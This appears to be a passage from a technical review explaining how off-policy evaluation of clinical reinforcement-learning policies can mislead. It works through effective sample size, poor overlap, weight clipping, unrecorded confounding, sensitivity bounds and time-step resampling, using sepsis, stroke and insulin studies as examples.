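An analyst can learn little about a treatment that clinicians almost never gave, even with exact knowledge of the clinicians' action probabilities. Overlap, also called positivity or full support, fails completely if clinicians never do what the policy recommends for some kind of patient. More often, overlap technically holds, but a few patients receive nearly all the weight in the estimate.

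### Kish's effective sample size

The usual measure of this problem is the *effective sample size* (ESS), which *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, attributes to Kish (1965):

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) is roughly the number of equally weighted patients whose average would vary as much as the weighted average does. It is n if all n patients have equal weights, and 1 if one patient has all the weight. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses the ratio of the ESS to the actual number of patients to check overlap.

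In the running example with no drug effect, 40 of the 1,000 patients have a weight of 16, 320 have a weight of 1, and 640 have a weight of 0.0625. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 10,562.5, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 1,000²/10,562.5, or about 95. An unweighted survival rate from 95 patients would have a standard deviation of 0.047, about the same as that of the weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimate from all 1,000.

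Each decision multiplies the average squared weight by 0.8²/0.2 + 0.2²/0.8 = 3.25. The effective sample size of the 1,000 patients therefore falls to about 308 after one decision, 95 after two and only 3 after five. If the new policy gave the drug with probability 0.25 instead of 0.8, the effective sample size would still be about 760 after 18 decisions.

An effective sample size (ESS) calculated from real data can be too high. With five decisions, nobody receives all five doses in about 73% of batches of 1,000 patients. In those batches, the largest possible weight, 1,024, is missing from the data, and the calculated ESS is typically about 17 instead of 3.

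A high ESS also doesn't show that the weights are correct. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) compared two ways of weighting trial participants to resemble a different population. As overlap worsened in its simulations of 2,000 people, the ESS fell from 828 to 134 with the calibrated weights, but only from 899 to 644 with weights from a conventional model. According to the paper, a model of the wrong form can look stable because it corrects too little.

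### Policies that recommend a single treatment

A *deterministic* policy always chooses the same action in a given state, so a patient whose treatment matched it at 17 of 18 decisions has a weight of zero. If clinicians had an 80% chance of agreeing with the policy at each decision, only 1.8% of patients would match it at all 18. With a 50% chance, about one patient in 262,000 would.

Patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout tend to have short stays, which give clinicians fewer chances to depart from it. Gottesman and colleagues learned a deterministic sepsis policy and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 received the recommended treatment throughout, and these patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients, who stayed for six steps on average.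 Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, but Kish's formula would give lower figures unless all the matching patients had equal weights.

Some analysts *soften* a deterministic policy by putting 99% of the probability on the recommended action and dividing the other 1% evenly among the rest. No weight is then exactly zero, but this usually changes the estimate little. Suppose there are 25 possible doses and a patient received one that clinicians choose 10% of the time but the policy does not recommend. The ratio for that decision is (0.01/24)/0.1, or about 0.004, so one disagreement divides the weight by 240. In the two-decision example, softening a policy of always giving the drug raises the ESS only from 40 to 42.

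Softening also changes the policy being evaluated. Over 18 decisions, the softened policy would depart from the original at least once for about 17% of patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, the values of the two policies could therefore differ by 0.17, and a lower bound for the softened policy is guaranteed to hold for the original only after subtracting that amount. Softening also cannot create overlap. If clinicians never gave the recommended dose, the softened policy still assigns that dose 99% of the time.

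*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses a stronger version. It gives 90% of the probability to the action the new policy recommends and distributes the other 10% according to the estimated clinicians' policy, which is the same as mixing the two policies with α = 0.9. Each step where the clinician's action differs from the recommended one then multiplies the weight by 0.1, however rare the clinician's action was. In an 18-step stay, though, 85% of patients would have at least one action drawn from the clinicians' policy.

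### A policy of treating nobody

Suppose half of patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill. Clinicians always treat the severely ill and never treat the mildly ill. Without treatment, 95% of mildly ill patients survive, but only 20% of severely ill patients would. With treatment, 60% of the severely ill survive, so current practice has a value of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.775. A policy of treating nobody would have a value of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575, so 200 more of every 1,000 patients would die.

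Every severely ill patient in the records was treated, so each has a weight of zero. Each mildly ill patient has a weight of 1. Ordinary importance sampling divides the number of mildly ill patients who survived by the total number of patients and gives 0.475. This estimate is 0.1 too low because it leaves out the severely ill patients who would have survived without treatment. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that, for single decisions, the bias is the expected reward from the actions that the old policy never took.

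WIS divides by the sum of the weights instead, so the calculation excludes the severely ill and the estimate is 0.95. With 1,000 patients, a 95% lower t bound based on ordinary importance sampling is about 0.45, which is below the true value, as it should be. A bootstrap lower bound based on WIS is about 0.93, far above both the true value and the value of current practice.

An analyst who reports only the WIS estimate and the ESS would miss the problem, because 500 patients with equal weights have an ESS of 500. The problem is visible in the average weight, which is 0.5 instead of 1.

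Ordinary importance sampling stays safe here only because no return is negative. The table shows what happens when analysts score the same outcomes differently.

| | Survival 1, death 0 | Survival +100, death −100 | Survival 0, death −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 0.775 | 55 | −0.225 |
| Treating nobody, true value | 0.575 | 15 | −0.425 |
| Treating nobody, ordinary importance sampling | 0.475 | 45 | −0.025 |
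| Treating nobody, WIS | 0.95 | 90 | −0.05 |

With negative returns, leaving out the severely ill removes deaths from the total, which makes the estimate too high. In the last column, even ordinary importance sampling makes treating nobody look much better than current practice. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) made this argument about sepsis in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, where they scored death as −15. They wrote that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients would get a misleadingly high value because clinicians rarely withhold it, so those patients' weights would be close to zero. Rescaling returns to between 0 and 1 before weighting restores the lower bound.

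The bound also depends on correct action probabilities. If the model used to estimate them ignored severity, each mildly ill patient would get a weight of 2 instead of 1. Ordinary importance sampling would then also give 0.95, and the average weight would be exactly 1.

Predicted outcomes can't reliably replace the missing data, because the model has no untreated severely ill patients to learn from. If it extrapolates from the mildly ill, it may predict 95% survival for everyone, and fitted Q evaluation will then give 0.95. The doubly robust estimate will also be 0.95, because it corrects predictions using only patients whose treatment the new policy might have chosen, and no severely ill patient received such a treatment. Agreement between the two estimates therefore wouldn't show that either is right.

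### Four estimators on the same sepsis patients

Gottesman and colleagues showed in 2018 that real sepsis records can produce this kind of result. They randomly split their 19,275 patients 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and evaluating it on the rest. For the evaluation, they used per-decision importance sampling, the doubly robust estimator, and a weighted version of each. Survival counted as +100 and death as −100, with later rewards discounted.

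The two unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. The weighted estimators gave plausible values, but Gottesman and colleagues see the unweighted results as a reason to distrust the weighted ones too, because both kinds of estimator depend on the same few patients.

They also estimated the learned policy's value from a fitted model. These estimates varied much less but were too optimistic. The clinicians' policy had a value of about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 50 if stays were of average length. The model's estimates went as high as 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

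Gottesman and colleagues then compared the learned policy with the clinicians' policy, random treatment and no treatment. Under the weighted doubly robust estimator, only the learned policy looked clearly better than the clinicians', although the typical values for all four were close. That advantage disappeared under weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no predictions. They suspected that the fitted model's overly optimistic predictions had inflated the doubly robust estimates.

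The weighted per-decision estimator instead seemed to favour never treating anyone. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy had received neither fluids nor vasopressors throughout their stay, and they were less ill than the rest. The same error produced the 0.95 in the example above.

### Effective sample sizes in later studies

Later studies that report the ESS have often found it to be tiny. Matsson and colleagues evaluated policies on 2,297 sepsis patients, using only the first 24 hours of treatment. Four policies learned by reinforcement learning had average ESS values between 1.7 and 19.3. With an ESS this small, the WIS estimate depends mostly on whether a handful of patients lived. A policy that chose treatments at random had an ESS of 1.6 and the highest estimated value of any policy, 97.9 out of 100, compared with 71.6 for the clinicians.

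Sun and Tang saw a related pattern among their candidate sepsis policies. When the ESS was small, the estimated value was close to 100, which would mean that every patient survived. The estimate fell as the ESS rose. About 94% of patients in their data survived, so a few heavily weighted patients could easily all be survivors. An analyst who picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one supported by very little evidence. For this reason, Sun and Tang required a minimum ESS, which they set by hand because no standard exists.

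Pei and colleagues developed a policy in which a language model proposes doses and a separate network trained on outcomes chooses among them. On 500 test patients, the effective sample size (ESS) was 1.9, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight. Yet the doubly robust estimate put the policy 0.214 above the clinicians on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300.

That interval is narrow partly because the bootstrap resamples the same 500 patients and keeps the fitted models fixed. The same method gave random treatment a value of −1.498, which is impossible on that scale. Fitted Q evaluation also favoured the new policy, by 0.685 to 0.567. It uses no weights, so the ESS doesn't apply to it, but it relies on predictions about treatments that may be rare in the records. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the low ESS limits what the estimates can support.

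Even a comparison policy that Pei and colleagues trained simply to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size (ESS) of only 2.46, because small differences between its probabilities and those of the estimated clinicians' policy multiplied over each stay. They also cite an earlier study with an ESS of 3.33 from 2,531 intensive-care admissions. In the stroke registry studied in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, 44,894 patients gave an ESS of about 94.

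Matsson and colleagues got much higher ESS values with policies built from common treatments. A policy that always chose the most common treatment in each state had an ESS of 64, and one that chose among the three most common in their usual proportions had an ESS of 629. The ESS fell to 6.9 when the policy chose whichever of those three had the best recorded outcomes.

### Advising only where clinicians' choices varied

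A low ESS is not inevitable. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a policy for treating low blood pressure that gives advice only where clinicians had treated similar patients differently. In other situations, patients continue to receive usual care.

They started with 15,653 intensive-care stays, divided into hourly steps for up to three days. Among patients with low blood pressure, they searched for states in which the most similar patients had received different treatments, and sorted these states into 19 groups. The policy chooses among no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both, without specifying doses. Consecutive hours in the same group count as one decision and hours outside the groups don't count, which makes each trajectory much shorter.

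Zhang and colleagues learned three policies, each with a different reward. The policies had effective sample sizes of 705, 771 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice and a few hundred at most in earlier attempts on the same database. All three also had better weighted importance sampling estimates than current practice. This is good evidence that a policy can differ from current practice and still leave most of the data usable.

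It is weaker evidence that the policies are better. Zhang and colleagues write that promising estimates do not guarantee that a treatment strategy is effective or even safe, and they present the policies as suggestions for clinicians to inspect. They also capped the importance weights at the 95th percentile, which can raise the effective sample size without adding information.

### What clipping does to the guarantee

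In the running example, only 4% of patients have a weight of 16, so the 95th percentile of the weights is 1. *Clipping* the weights at 1 raises the ESS from 95 to 441. But if the drug is harmful when given twice, so that the new policy's true value is 0.508, the clipped WIS estimate is 0.67, close to the 0.688 for current practice. This is because clipping leaves the patients who received the drug twice with too little weight for the estimate to reflect the harm.

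With ordinary importance sampling, clipping the same weights gives an estimate of 0.268. This is far too low, but a lower bound based on it is still correct, for the same reason that large weighted returns can be cut off in Thomas and colleagues' 2015 theorem. As in that theorem, the cut-off must not depend on the test patients, so setting it at a percentile of their own weights would make the guarantee approximate. With WIS, clipping also reduces the denominator, so the estimate can move in either direction.

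Pei and colleagues clipped the ratio at each step instead of the final weight, raising ratios below 1/20 to 1/20 and lowering those above 20 to 20. This changed 47% of the ratios. Raising a small ratio gives extra weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would rarely or never choose, so even ordinary importance sampling could then overestimate the policy's value. Clipping made little difference to the doubly robust estimate here (0.881 with clipping, 0.877 without), but it did not fix the low ESS either.

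### Shorter horizons and abstaining

Reducing the number of decisions is often more effective. Suppose clinicians give a drug with probability 0.2 at each decision and the new policy would give it with probability 0.4. Over a three-day stay, 1,000 patients give an effective sample size (ESS) of about 18 with a decision every four hours (18 decisions) and about 134 with one every eight hours (nine decisions). Sun and Tang found a similar effect in sepsis records. The highest ESS among their candidate policies was about 80 with one-hour steps and more than 350 with eight-hour steps.

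The guarantee then applies to a cruder policy. A clinician following a policy that sets the dose every eight hours cannot change it when blood pressure falls after two. The records also group together different ways of giving the same total amount of fluid, such as all at once or gradually. The estimated value assumes that clinicians would keep using these methods in the same proportions for similar patients.

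Another option is to keep the four-hour steps but apply the new policy only to the first two decisions, with usual care afterwards. Every later ratio is 1 because the new policy and the clinicians' policy are the same from then on. In the running example, the ESS would be 95 even if the full stay had 18 decisions. The lower bound remains exact if the action probabilities for those two decisions are known, but it applies only to a policy that returns to usual care after eight hours.

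*Abstaining* works in the same way, except that the patient's state determines when usual care applies. It has another advantage in medicine, because the ratio is 1 wherever the policy abstains, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate the clinicians' probabilities there. The analyst must choose when to abstain without using the test patients, and clinicians must continue to give usual care when the policy abstains. Regularly seeing a computer's advice about other patients might change the care they give.

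Abstaining differs from dropping patients. In the example of treating nobody, a policy that abstains for the severely ill matches current practice, and importance sampling correctly gives 0.775. An analyst who drops the severely ill gets 0.95, which is correct for mildly ill patients but not for the whole hospital. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that discarding or reweighting patients to cope with poor overlap usually changes the population that the estimate describes.

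Pei and colleagues used a partial form of abstaining at a second hospital, with 571 patients. They mixed each new policy with the estimated clinicians' policy until no ratio was above 20 or below 1/20. They also required the ESS to be at least ten and at least 10% of the number of patients used to set the mixture. For three comparison policies, the ESS was at least 97 in every test group of about 190 patients. The main policy's estimated advantage was now only 0.058, with a 95% interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Better overlap may not fully explain the smaller gain, because the hospital, the patients and the available actions were also different.

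These methods can find the better of two treatments that clinicians already use, but they cannot evaluate one that nobody has tried. Their results also depend on why clinicians' choices varied. Zhang and colleagues found that clinicians were divided in the two groups of patients with the most severe low blood pressure, where two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment. They suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save some of these patients. The researchers also read the notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from the policy's advice, and found general plans but no reasons for the specific choices.

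## When the record leaves out why patients were treated

A lower bound can be wrong when the record omits the reasons for clinicians' choices. A clinician may treat a patient because she looks grey and confused, and those signs may also help predict whether she will die. If nobody writes them down, they become an *unrecorded confounder*, an influence on both treatment and outcome that is missing from the data. Good overlap and an accurate model of the recorded choices do not solve this problem.

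### A harmful policy that passes the test

Suppose half of patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Clinicians can tell which are which, but the records don't show it. They make one decision per patient, giving a drug to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. The drug raises survival in both groups, from 40% to 60% among severe patients and from 90% to 95% among mild ones. The table shows what happens to 2,000 patients.

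| | Treated | Survivors among the treated | Untreated | Survivors among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 540 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 95 | 900 | 810 |
| Total, as recorded | 1,000 | 635 | 1,000 | 850 |

Under current practice, 1,485 of the 2,000 patients survive, so its value is 0.7425. If clinicians never gave the drug, the survival rate would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and 185 more patients would die.

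The analyst sees only the bottom row. Clinicians treated half of the patients, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the estimated value of never treating is 2 × 850/2,000 = 0.85. This estimate is too high because most untreated patients were mildly ill. If the records included severity, untreated patients would get a weight of 10 if severely ill and 1.11 if mildly ill, and the estimate would be 0.65.

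None of the usual checks reveals the error. The weights average exactly 1, the effective sample size is 1,000, and the estimated treatment probability matches the observed frequency. Weighted importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust estimate all give 0.85 as well. Each assumes that without treatment the treated patients would have survived as often as the untreated ones, but only 45% of the treated patients would have.

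The t bound for these 2,000 patients is 0.81, and Hoeffding's inequality, which is very conservative, still gives 0.795. With either bound, the harmful policy passes a test against 0.7425 in more than 99% of batches. With 20,000 patients, the t bound rises to 0.84, because more data bring the bound closer to the estimate without correcting the estimate's bias. The policy of treating everyone has a true value of 0.775, but its estimated value is 0.635, which makes it look worse than current practice.

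No one could detect the mistake from the records, even with data on millions of patients. If another hospital's clinicians chose treatments at random and the drug lowered survival from 85% to 63.5%, its records would look the same, but the value of never treating really would be 0.85. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use clinical knowledge, not statistics, to judge whether they have measured every important influence.

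In sepsis, there is good reason to doubt that the record includes everything that affects both treatment and survival. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so their other illnesses go unrecorded. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, affects survival and can also delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the first antibiotics.

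The error can go in either direction. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) explains that a drug looks worse than it is if doctors give it to sicker patients, and better than it is for the average patient if they give it only to those likely to benefit. Its main medical example is hormone replacement therapy. Early observational research suggested that the therapy prevented coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for this. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study alongside a randomised trial. In the observational study, hormone users had 40–50% less heart disease. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among women assigned hormones that the researchers stopped that part early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

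### A stroke policy whose advantage disappeared

Illness severity can distort a result even when the records include it. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, published in August 2026, Kihun Rhee used a registry of 129,033 stroke admissions to 20 South Korean hospitals to look for better choices of drugs to prevent clots, with or without a statin. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after a national guideline changed in 2018.

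There were two decisions for each patient, one during acute treatment and one at discharge, with six options at each. The state included 421 features. The main reward was based on disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided the score by six and reversed its sign, then added an extra penalty for death and a small bonus for an excellent recovery. A second version of the reward also penalised worsening in the first 72 hours.

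Rhee learned policies with conservative Q-learning, a method that discourages rarely tried actions, and compared them with doctors' choices using fitted Q evaluation. With the original rewards, the learned policies appeared to improve on doctors' choices. To test this result, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from 743 features known at admission, none of them treatments. The adjusted reward counted only the difference between actual and predicted disability.

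| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Disability at three months, adjusted | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Disability and early worsening, both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
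| Disability at one year, adjusted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

Even the unadjusted gains were tiny. A gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 points on the disability scale, and Rhee considers one full point the smallest difference that matters to patients. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if 15 results from overlapping sets of patients were independent.

Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding" because the original reward partly reflects how ill patients were on arrival. This explanation is incomplete, because subtracting a prediction based only on admission data changes every policy's value by the same amount and so should not change the difference between a given policy and the doctors. The fall in the estimated gain suggests that fitted Q evaluation had not adjusted properly for severity, although the learned policy may also have changed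 with the reward. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit. Rhee puts this loss at no more than 27%, and restoring that much would raise the estimated gain from +0.0033 to only about +0.0045.

Importance sampling could not answer the question, because the 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of only 93.6. The largest weight was about 10¹⁵ after only two decisions. A weight that large requires the model of doctors' behaviour to have assigned a probability below one in 30 million to a treatment that a patient received.

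Rhee also calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strongly an unrecorded confounder would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18.4, which normally indicates a very robust finding, but most of the gain disappeared after adjustment for recorded severity. The calculation is also doubtful because it divides the gain by its standard error, so the E-value rises with precision even if the gain stays the same. The E-value was 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the 15 results were counted as independent. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard.

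### The worst case for one decision

A *sensitivity analysis* of the policy's value avoids that conversion. The analyst assumes a limit on how much unrecorded factors could have influenced treatment, then calculates the lowest value consistent with the records and the limit.

Kallus and Zhou use a limit that the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, called the *marginal sensitivity model*. Ek and colleagues' limit on errors in treatment odds has the same form. Let u stand for everything relevant that the records omit. The odds of a treatment are its probability divided by the probability of not receiving it, and the model assumes that

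1/Γ ≤ (odds of a given s and u) / (odds of a given s alone) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, nothing unrecorded affects treatment. If Γ is 2 and the recorded probability is 0.5, the true probability for a particular patient can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. For a policy that always chooses a, the correct weight for a patient who received a is then between

1 + (1/b(a|s) − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ × (1/b(a|s) − 1)

In the example of never treating, b is 0.5, so the correct weight of each untreated patient is between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. Untreated patients who died make up 7.5% of the records and each counts at most 1 + Γ times, so survival is at least 1 − 0.075 × (1 + Γ). Untreated survivors make up 42.5% and each counts at least 1 + 1/Γ times, so survival is also at least 0.425 × (1 + 1/Γ). The worst-case value is the higher of these two figures. A similar calculation gives the best case.

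| Γ | Possible probability of treatment | Lowest value of never treating | Highest value of never treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.775 | 0.888 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 9 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.472 | 0.917 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0.425 | 0.925 |

The worst case falls below current practice's 0.7425 when Γ exceeds about 2.4, a break-even point researchers call the *design sensitivity*. The true Γ in the example is 9, so an analyst who knew that would reject the policy. These figures don't include sampling error. With 2,000 patients, a 95% lower bound on the worst case would typically fall below 0.7425 once Γ passed about 2.0.

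But an analyst cannot determine Γ from the records. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who make the decisions. The analyst can also hide an important recorded variable, such as blood pressure, and measure how much it changes the odds of treatment. This is a useful comparison, but the missing factor may matter more than any recorded one.

The worst case can also be too pessimistic. With Γ set to its true value of 9, the bound is 0.472, well below the actual 0.65, because the calculation allows the unrecorded factor to predict perfectly who will die. When the records contain several patient states, some of this pessimism is unnecessary because the correct weights must average 1 within every state. Earlier methods that used linear programming nevertheless gave needlessly low bounds, according to *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023).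 Dorn and Guo derived the tightest possible bound in 2022.

The model also cannot account for outcomes that never appear among untreated patients in the records. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) shows that the model treats the outcomes treated patients would have had without treatment as a reweighted version of untreated patients' outcomes. If no untreated patient in the records had died, there would be no deaths to reweight, and the worst-case survival rate without treatment would be 100% for any finite Γ. The paper proposes a different model for cases where the two groups differ too much.

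Kallus and Zhou's algorithm looks for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as treating everyone or nobody. They prove that with enough data the learned policy is no worse than the baseline, provided that Γ is large enough. They tested the method on partly simulated data from the hormone studies, learning policies from the observational patients and checking them against the trial. Ordinary policy learning caused harm, while their method could improve on the baseline.

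### Why the interval grows over many decisions

Slight confounding at each decision can become overwhelming over a hospital stay. Namkoong and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. In a medical version, half of patients will survive and half will die, whatever anyone does. Clinicians have a faint sense of who will survive. At each decision, they give 59% of the future survivors and 41% of the others a drug that has no effect.

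Always giving the drug therefore has a value of 0.5. Even with unlimited data and probabilities that depend on the full treatment history, importance sampling estimates this value as 0.59 after one decision, 0.85 after five and 0.998 after 18. The estimates are too high because almost all the patients who received every dose were going to survive.

Worst-case bounds must allow for this. Suppose patients face 18 decisions, clinicians withhold the drug half the time at each one, and the records again put survival without treatment at 0.85. If Γ is 1.5 at every decision, the lowest possible survival without treatment is about 0.05, compared with 0.81 for a single decision. If Γ is only 1.1 at each of the 18 decisions, it is 0.64.

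Namkoong and colleagues get much tighter bounds by assuming that unrecorded factors affect just one known decision. They define Γ slightly differently, as a limit on the ratio of treatment odds between any two patients with the same record. In the example of never treating, the treated patients' odds of surviving without the drug would be at least 1/Γ times those of the untreated patients. The untreated patients' odds were 0.85/0.15 = 5.7, so with Γ = 2 the treated patients' odds would be at least 2.8, or a 74% chance of survival, and the policy's value would be at least 0.79.

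For more realistic records, the method fits a model with a squared-error loss that penalises overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates. The model then gives cautious predictions of how patients would have done under the treatment they did not get. Importance weights account for the other decisions.

They tested the method on a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions per patient, where an unrecorded factor affected only the first decision about antibiotics. Ordinary off-policy evaluation exaggerated the benefit of giving antibiotics immediately. But the benefit was real, and the new bounds confirmed it for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, above the true value of 5. A simpler bound, which divides or multiplies each weight by Γ, confirmed it only up to 1.75.

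A second simulation modeled speech therapy for children with autism, in which therapists decided after 12 weeks whether to add a speech-generating device. When the adaptive policy was worse than using the device from the start, ordinary evaluation still ranked it higher. Under the new bound with Γ = 2, confounding could explain the apparent advantage.

These results depend on knowing which decision is confounded. That is plausible when a first dose of antibiotics is followed by a strict protocol, but much less so for fluids and vasopressors, which clinicians adjust throughout a stay according to how the patient looks. Namkoong and colleagues also found that poor overlap became a problem beyond about ten decisions.

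Other methods allow limited confounding at every step but restrict how it carries over from one step to the next. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), as its title indicates, requires the recorded states to form a Markov process, meaning that earlier records don't help predict what comes next once the current state and action are known. Lasting unrecorded severity would usually violate this requirement, because a patient's earlier treatments would give clues about that severity and so help predict what comes next.

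### Instruments and proxies

Two other approaches try to recover the correct value instead of bounding it. One uses an *instrument*, which is something that changes treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a drug shortage reduces the share of patients treated from 50% to 30%, and survival falls from 74% to 72%. If the two-point fall is due entirely to the 20% of patients who missed treatment because of the shortage, the drug would have raised their survival by ten percentage points. This is valid only if the shortage did not affect other care and the patients who arrived during it were similar to those who arrived before. The estimate also covers only the patients whose treatment changed, so applying it to a whole policy requires an assumption about everyone else. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) applies instruments to off-policy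 evaluation.

Good instruments are hard to find in hospital records. Rhee tried using each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as an instrument in a study of 6,458 stroke patients with an irregular heartbeat. The rate strongly predicted treatment, but patients at high- and low-prescribing hospitals differed on 10 of 28 checks. Rhee concluded that the rate reflected other hospital practices that also affect recovery, and rejected the result.

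A *proxy* is a recorded variable that reflects the missing factor. Proxy methods usually need two. One may be related to the treatment decision but must not affect the outcome directly, and the other may be related to the outcome but must not be affected by the treatment. Both must vary enough with the missing factor to distinguish its levels, a condition called completeness. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) applies this idea to sequences of decisions with hidden states. The records alone cannot confirm that a proxy is valid, so clinicians again have to judge whether it is.

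### Information lost by grouping patients

Researchers can also create a confounder by discarding information that the hospital recorded, for example by sorting severe and mild patients into the same group. The choice of groups also greatly affects the policy. Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policies agreed on only about 26% of treatment choices when the random starting point of the sorting changed. With 200 groups instead of 100, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. Several doses might work equally well, so low agreement doesn't prove that any of the policies is bad. But a lower bound for one policy doesn't apply to the others, and clinicians would have no reason to prefer the policy that one random start produced.

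Leaving treatments out of the algorithm's options causes a similar problem. In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues let the algorithm decide only when to put patients on a ventilator. It recommended ventilation much more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to identify patients who needed more care and ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

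Lee and colleagues offer a partial fix for grouped data with a single decision. Grouping causes problems only when it mixes different importance weights, so an analyst can split the groups by weight before looking at outcomes. In 24 recommendation tasks, splitting each group into up to 64 parts reduced the uncertainty from grouping by a median of 93%. The method needs the original detailed records and known action probabilities, and it cannot recover anything the hospital never measured.

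### Time steps that reverse cause and effect

The length of a time step also affects results in ways that are easy to miss. Of 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour steps, a convention that Komorowski and colleagues made popular. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, converting actions between step lengths. Policies with one- and two-hour steps did best overall when training used a fixed model of clinicians' choices, but the pattern changed with a different training method.

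The order of events within a step matters too. If the state includes a blood glucose reading that a nurse took after giving insulin, the analysis treats a result of the dose as a reason for it. Researchers often avoid this by taking the state from the previous step, but that state can miss the change that prompted the treatment. Suppose glucose is normal from 8 a.m. to noon and rises sharply at 1 p.m., and a nurse increases the insulin at 1:30. With four-hour steps, the records will appear to show that the nurse increased insulin when glucose was normal, and that glucose then rose.

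Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same time step, grouping the data into steps reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases. Averaging the readings within a step also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

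They then tested this on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator where decisions came at irregular times. A trained program stood in for a competent clinician and generated the records. Policies learned from records grouped into four-hour steps all performed worse than this program, and up to 60% worse than policies learned from the original timings. Fitted Q evaluation on the grouped records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records, so grouping caused most of the error.

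Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had regrouped their data by time. The simulation may overstate the harm from regrouping, since it had fewer measurements than a real intensive care unit. It may also understate the harm, because its decision times were random. Real clinicians return sooner when a patient is getting worse, so the timing of a decision may contain information about severity that fixed time steps discard.

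### Outcomes missing for a reason

Records can also omit outcomes, and the patients with missing outcomes often differ from the rest. In the stroke registry, about 4,900 patients admitted after the 2018 guideline had no three-month disability score. Their average severity on arrival was 6.8 on the standard stroke scale, compared with 4.0 for the patients Rhee analysed.

Suppose 70% of patients recover well, and the hospital records 90% of good outcomes but only 50% of bad ones. Then 81% of recorded outcomes are good. A lower bound based on these patients would approach 0.81 as data accumulated, although the true value is 0.70.

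Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the patient's next recorded state to fill the gap. In the example, suppose a later blood test is normal for 80% of patients with good outcomes and 30% of those with bad ones. The analyst can learn these rates from patients with recorded outcomes, then look for two scores whose average is 1 for good outcomes and 0 for bad ones:

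0.8 × (score if normal) + 0.2 × (score if abnormal) = 1

0.3 × (score if normal) + 0.7 × (score if abnormal) = 0

The solution is a score of 1.4 for a normal test and −0.6 for an abnormal one. Among the patients with missing outcomes, 32% did well and about 46% had a normal test. Their average score is 0.32, which matches the share who did well, and the overall estimate returns to 0.70.

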